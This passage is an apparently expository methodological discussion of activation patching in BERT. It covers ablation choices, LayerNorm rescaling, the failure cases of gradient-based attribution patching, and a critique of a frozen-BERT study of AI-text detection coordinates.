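In the cross-encoder preprint, the documents in the printed example pairs differ in length. One ends "in Canada." and the other "in Canada. Quebec." The preprint mentions no filler, so the experiment may have used the pairs as printed. If so, the final [SEP] moved, and some of the measured effect could come from the added length. Lu and colleagues find almost identical head effects for repeated words and related words, with a correlation of 0.9996, but this would not rule out a length effect because both sets add text at the end. Adding an irrelevant word of the same token length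 to the baseline would rule it out.

Very similar inputs create a different problem, because the denominator of $E$ approaches zero. If the clean and corrupted scores differ by 0.01 and a patch changes the score by 0.02, then $E$ is 2. If the scores differ by 4, the same change gives an $E$ of 0.005. In one of the original TAS-B datasets, a filler was supposed to replace every occurrence of a query word. Van Marken and Petcu found that only 1,029 documents, about 10%, contained any replacement, so many of the pairs were identical. They dropped this experiment as unreliable.

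The sign can also flip when the change to a document lowers its score instead of raising it. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) describes a mix of positive and negative effects in such cases. Van Marken and Petcu found that one more copy of a query word lowered the score in about 8% of pairs when the word had already been added once, and in 39% when it had been added ten times. They excluded these pairs. Reporting the unnormalised change in score alongside $E$ would show such cases without discarding them.

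### Zero, mean or donor

The replacement value matters most for large coordinates. If a coordinate is always close to 15, setting it to zero gives the network a vector unlike any it received in training. The resulting damage shows that BERT needs the coordinate to be near 15, but not that variation between 14 and 16 carries information. Replacing the coordinate with its mean, or with its value from a donor run, tests whether that variation matters.

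If a coordinate depends on the token, its mean may be a value that no token has. For example, if the coordinate is 15 at [SEP] and periods and 5 at an equal number of other tokens, the mean is 10. Using a separate mean for each kind of token avoids this. A donor value is always one that some token has, but copying a word's value into a [SEP] creates a combination of coordinates that may never occur naturally.

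Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the choice between zero, mean and resampled values can change patching results and even the circuit that researchers recover. Chen and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation on the four heads in TAS-B, and performance dropped significantly with each, so their result does not depend on zero ablation alone. However, they ablated the outputs of whole heads, not outlier dimensions in the hidden vector.

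### How LayerNorm spreads a one-coordinate patch

Replacing one coordinate also changes the others at the next LayerNorm. Suppose that 767 coordinates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the remaining one is 15. The standard deviation of the whole vector is 0.736. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers it to 0.500, so the other coordinates are about 1.47 times (0.736/0.500) as large after LayerNorm as they would be without the replacement. The table compares this with other replacements.

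| Replacement for 15 | New value | Factor for the other 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.47 |
| Mean for the same kind of token | 14 | 1.04 |
| Donor of the same kind | 16 | 0.96 |
| Donor of another kind | 5 | 1.39 |

A donor of the wrong kind causes almost as much rescaling as zeroing does. These figures come from the formula, not from measurements of BERT, and they omit whatever the next sublayer adds to the vector before LayerNorm.

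The enlarged coordinates can then sharpen attention. Suppose the patch applies at every position, and the queries and keys in the next layer depend only on those 767 coordinates. If both grow by a factor of 1.47, their dot products grow by a factor of 2.17. In the fifteen-token example, the score advantage of [SEP] rises from 4 to 8.7, and its attention weight rises from 0.80 to 0.998. A researcher might attribute this change to the zeroed coordinate, although that coordinate contributed nothing to the score itself.

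In a pre-LN model, the rescaling would affect only the sublayers' copies, but in BERT the rescaled vector itself continues through the network.

One way to separate the two effects is to run the patch twice, once normally and once with $\sigma$ held at its value from the unpatched run. The difference between the results is the effect of the rescaling. This would be especially useful for coordinates 308 and 381, because the experiments that established their importance set them to zero. Comparing the results of setting them to zero and to their mean for each kind of token would show how much of the damage comes from losing information and how much from the unusual scale.

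### When a gradient replaces the patch

Patching each of fifteen positions after each of twelve layers takes 180 patched runs. Patching every coordinate separately would take 138,240. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from the two original runs and one gradient calculation:

$$\Delta m\approx (a_{\text{donor}}-a_{\text{target}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big|_{\text{target}} .$$

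Here $a$ is the activation to be patched, and the target is the run that receives the patch. The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the target's activation and the donor's. If the [SEP] vectors are identical, the first factor is zero, so this method gives the same uninformative null result as an actual patch.

Attention sinks can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a head chooses between "store" and [SEP], and the output equals its weight on "store". In the target run, the score for "store" is 6 lower than the score for [SEP], so its weight is 0.002. In the donor run, the score for "store" is 2 higher, so its weight is 0.88. The true effect of the patch is 0.88. The softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, with a derivative of 0.0025, so multiplying the derivative by the score change of 8 gives an estimate of only 0.02.

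LayerNorm can cause the same failure. If the large coordinate starts at zero, a slight change in it has no effect on $\sigma$, so the gradient predicts no rescaling. But raising it to 15 shrinks the other coordinates by 32%. The table shows both examples in each direction. The last column averages the gradient over five equal steps toward the donor.

| Change | True effect | Gradient estimate | Five-step average |
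|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moves from [SEP] to "store" | +0.88 | +0.02 | +0.94 |
| Attention moves from "store" to [SEP] | −0.88 | −0.84 | −0.78 |
| Large coordinate from 0 to 15 (change in scale of others) | −0.32 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| Large coordinate from 15 to 0 (change in scale of others) | +0.47 | +0.54 | +0.41 |

The estimate fails completely in one direction and works quite well in the other, so computing it in both directions is a useful check that takes little compute. However, a large disagreement could also reflect redundancy between components.

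AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) recomputes the attention weights exactly when the patch changes a query or key, and uses the gradient only for what follows. In the example, this gives the correct 0.88. To handle cases where an activation's direct effect and its effects through later layers nearly cancel, AtP* also blocks the gradient at one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Neither change deals with LayerNorm's curvature.

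EAP-IG (Hanna et al., 2024) scores the connections between components. Like integrated gradients, it averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and clean ones, which helps with both softmax and LayerNorm. The five-step column illustrates the idea but oversimplifies it. EAP-IG mixes the input embeddings of "store" and "garage", so attention scores deep in the network don't necessarily change in equal steps. The mixtures also don't correspond to any real word, so the network may behave unusually on them.

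### A patching study of frozen BERT

The most detailed recent experiment with BERT's individual coordinates is in Blicharz and Grunwald's *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026). They looked for coordinates that distinguish AI-written from human-written text in BERT-base-uncased, without training the model further. For each text, they joined the [CLS] vectors from the outputs of all 12 layers into one list of 9,216 numbers. They used 3,750 human and 3,750 AI texts for each of six text generators.

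A linear classifier with a penalty that sets most weights to zero selected 53 to 92 of these coordinates. A second linear classifier, the probe, used all 9,216 and reached 90.5 to 98.8% accuracy. Blicharz and Grunwald then replaced the selected values of a human text with those of an AI text from the same domain, such as news or books, and vice versa, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

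| Intervention | Selected coordinates | Random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| AI values in human texts, answers changed | 1.07–8.15% | 0.08–0.79% |
| Human values in AI texts, answers changed | 0.65–5.74% | 0.07–0.77% |
| Replacement with means, loss of accuracy | 0.03–1.06 points | 0.00–0.06 points |

The selected sets changed the answer 10 to 16 times as often as random ones in the first direction and 7 to 12 times as often in the second. Mean ablation lowered performance by at most 0.11 points for five generators and by 1.06 for the sixth, Cohere. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase". "Easy to inject" is too strong, since 92 to 99% of the human texts kept their classification after the injection.

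As described, the patch changes the probe's input, not BERT's computation. An ordinary patch to [CLS] in layer 5 would cause layers 6 to 12 to recompute their vectors, but here those vectors stay the same. Only the layer 12 coordinates avoid this problem, because BERT has no later layers to recompute. They make up about a third of the consistently selected coordinates for the four instruction-tuned generators, and less than 14% for the other two. The results are therefore causal evidence about the probe, but mostly not about BERT.

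For a linear probe, one can calculate the effect of a patch directly. With $w_i$ as the weight on coordinate $i$ and $S$ as the selected set, the probe's score changes by

$$\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,(z_i^{\text{donor}}-z_i^{\text{target}}) .$$

This also explains much of the contrast with mean ablation. Because the data contain equal numbers of human and AI texts, the overall mean lies halfway between the two class averages. Replacing activations with that mean therefore moves the selected part of the score only half as far, on average, as patching in a donor from the other class does. The effect of mean ablation is also reported as a change in accuracy, where new errors and newly correct answers can cancel out.

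The selected coordinates are more informative than the low rates of change suggest. A new classifier given only the 45 to 62 most consistently selected coordinates reached 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy. The full probe was trained with a penalty on large weights, which favors spreading weight over correlated coordinates, so part of the apparent redundancy may come from the probe itself.

Blicharz and Grunwald standardised all 9,216 coordinates before they trained either classifier. Without this step, large coordinates could easily have distorted the selection, because the penalty would have favoured coordinates with high variance, which need smaller weights to have the same effect. Standardisation also makes each coordinate's training mean zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation are the same operation here.

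The selection nevertheless includes coordinate 308 of layer 12, which has the same index as one of the two outlier dimensions in BERT-base-uncased. It was selected consistently for GPT-4 and LLaMA texts and is one of 17 core coordinates that recur for at least three generators. The paper does not identify 308 as an outlier. It doesn't mention 381, the other outlier dimension, but it doesn't list every selected coordinate, so 381 may be among them.

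Among the ten most heavily weighted coordinates, coordinate 308 had the strongest correlation with a simple text statistic for both GPT-4 and LLaMA. Its rank correlation with mean word length was 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for LLaMA, so mean word length explains only 16 to 20% of the variance. Long words tend to be rare, so this might be related to the coordinate's known correlation with token frequency.

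### Choosing the comparison

Same-domain donors prevent a patch from turning a film review into a news report, but the donor and recipient texts can still differ in other ways, such as length. The [CLS] vector may reflect a text's length as well as its style. Blicharz and Grunwald tested word length, sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density, but not total token count. Matching donors to recipients on token count would rule out length as an explanation for the patch's effect.

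Their random sets match the selected sets only in size. Coordinates chosen because they separate the classes can be expected to change a classifier's answer more often than coordinates chosen at random. A harder comparison would use random coordinates that separate the two classes about as well on their own. Matching the original magnitudes would add little, because standardisation has already put all the probe's inputs on the same scale.

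Magnitude matters a lot when patching BERT's forward pass, but there may be no other coordinate as large as the outlier to use as a control. An alternative is to patch enough ordinary coordinates together to match the total size of the change. For example, moving the outlier from 15 to 5 is a squared change of 100. If ordinary coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5, replacing one with the value from an unrelated donor gives an average squared change of 0.5, so patching about 200 of them would move the vector equally far. If this affects the prediction as much as patching the outlier does, the size of the change is enough to explain the outlier's effect. If it affects the prediction much less, the difference could come from the outlier's content or from the rescaling at LayerNorm, and holding LayerNorm's $\sigma$ fixed would help to tell which.

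A control input pair is also useful. In the example, one could keep "store" and replace "man" with "boy", which should have little effect on the choice between "milk" and "gas". If patching in activations from that run changes the prediction about as much as patching in activations from the "garage" run, the effect comes from something other than the location. The comparison should use the raw change in $m$, because the denominator of $E$ is close to zero when the replacement has little effect.
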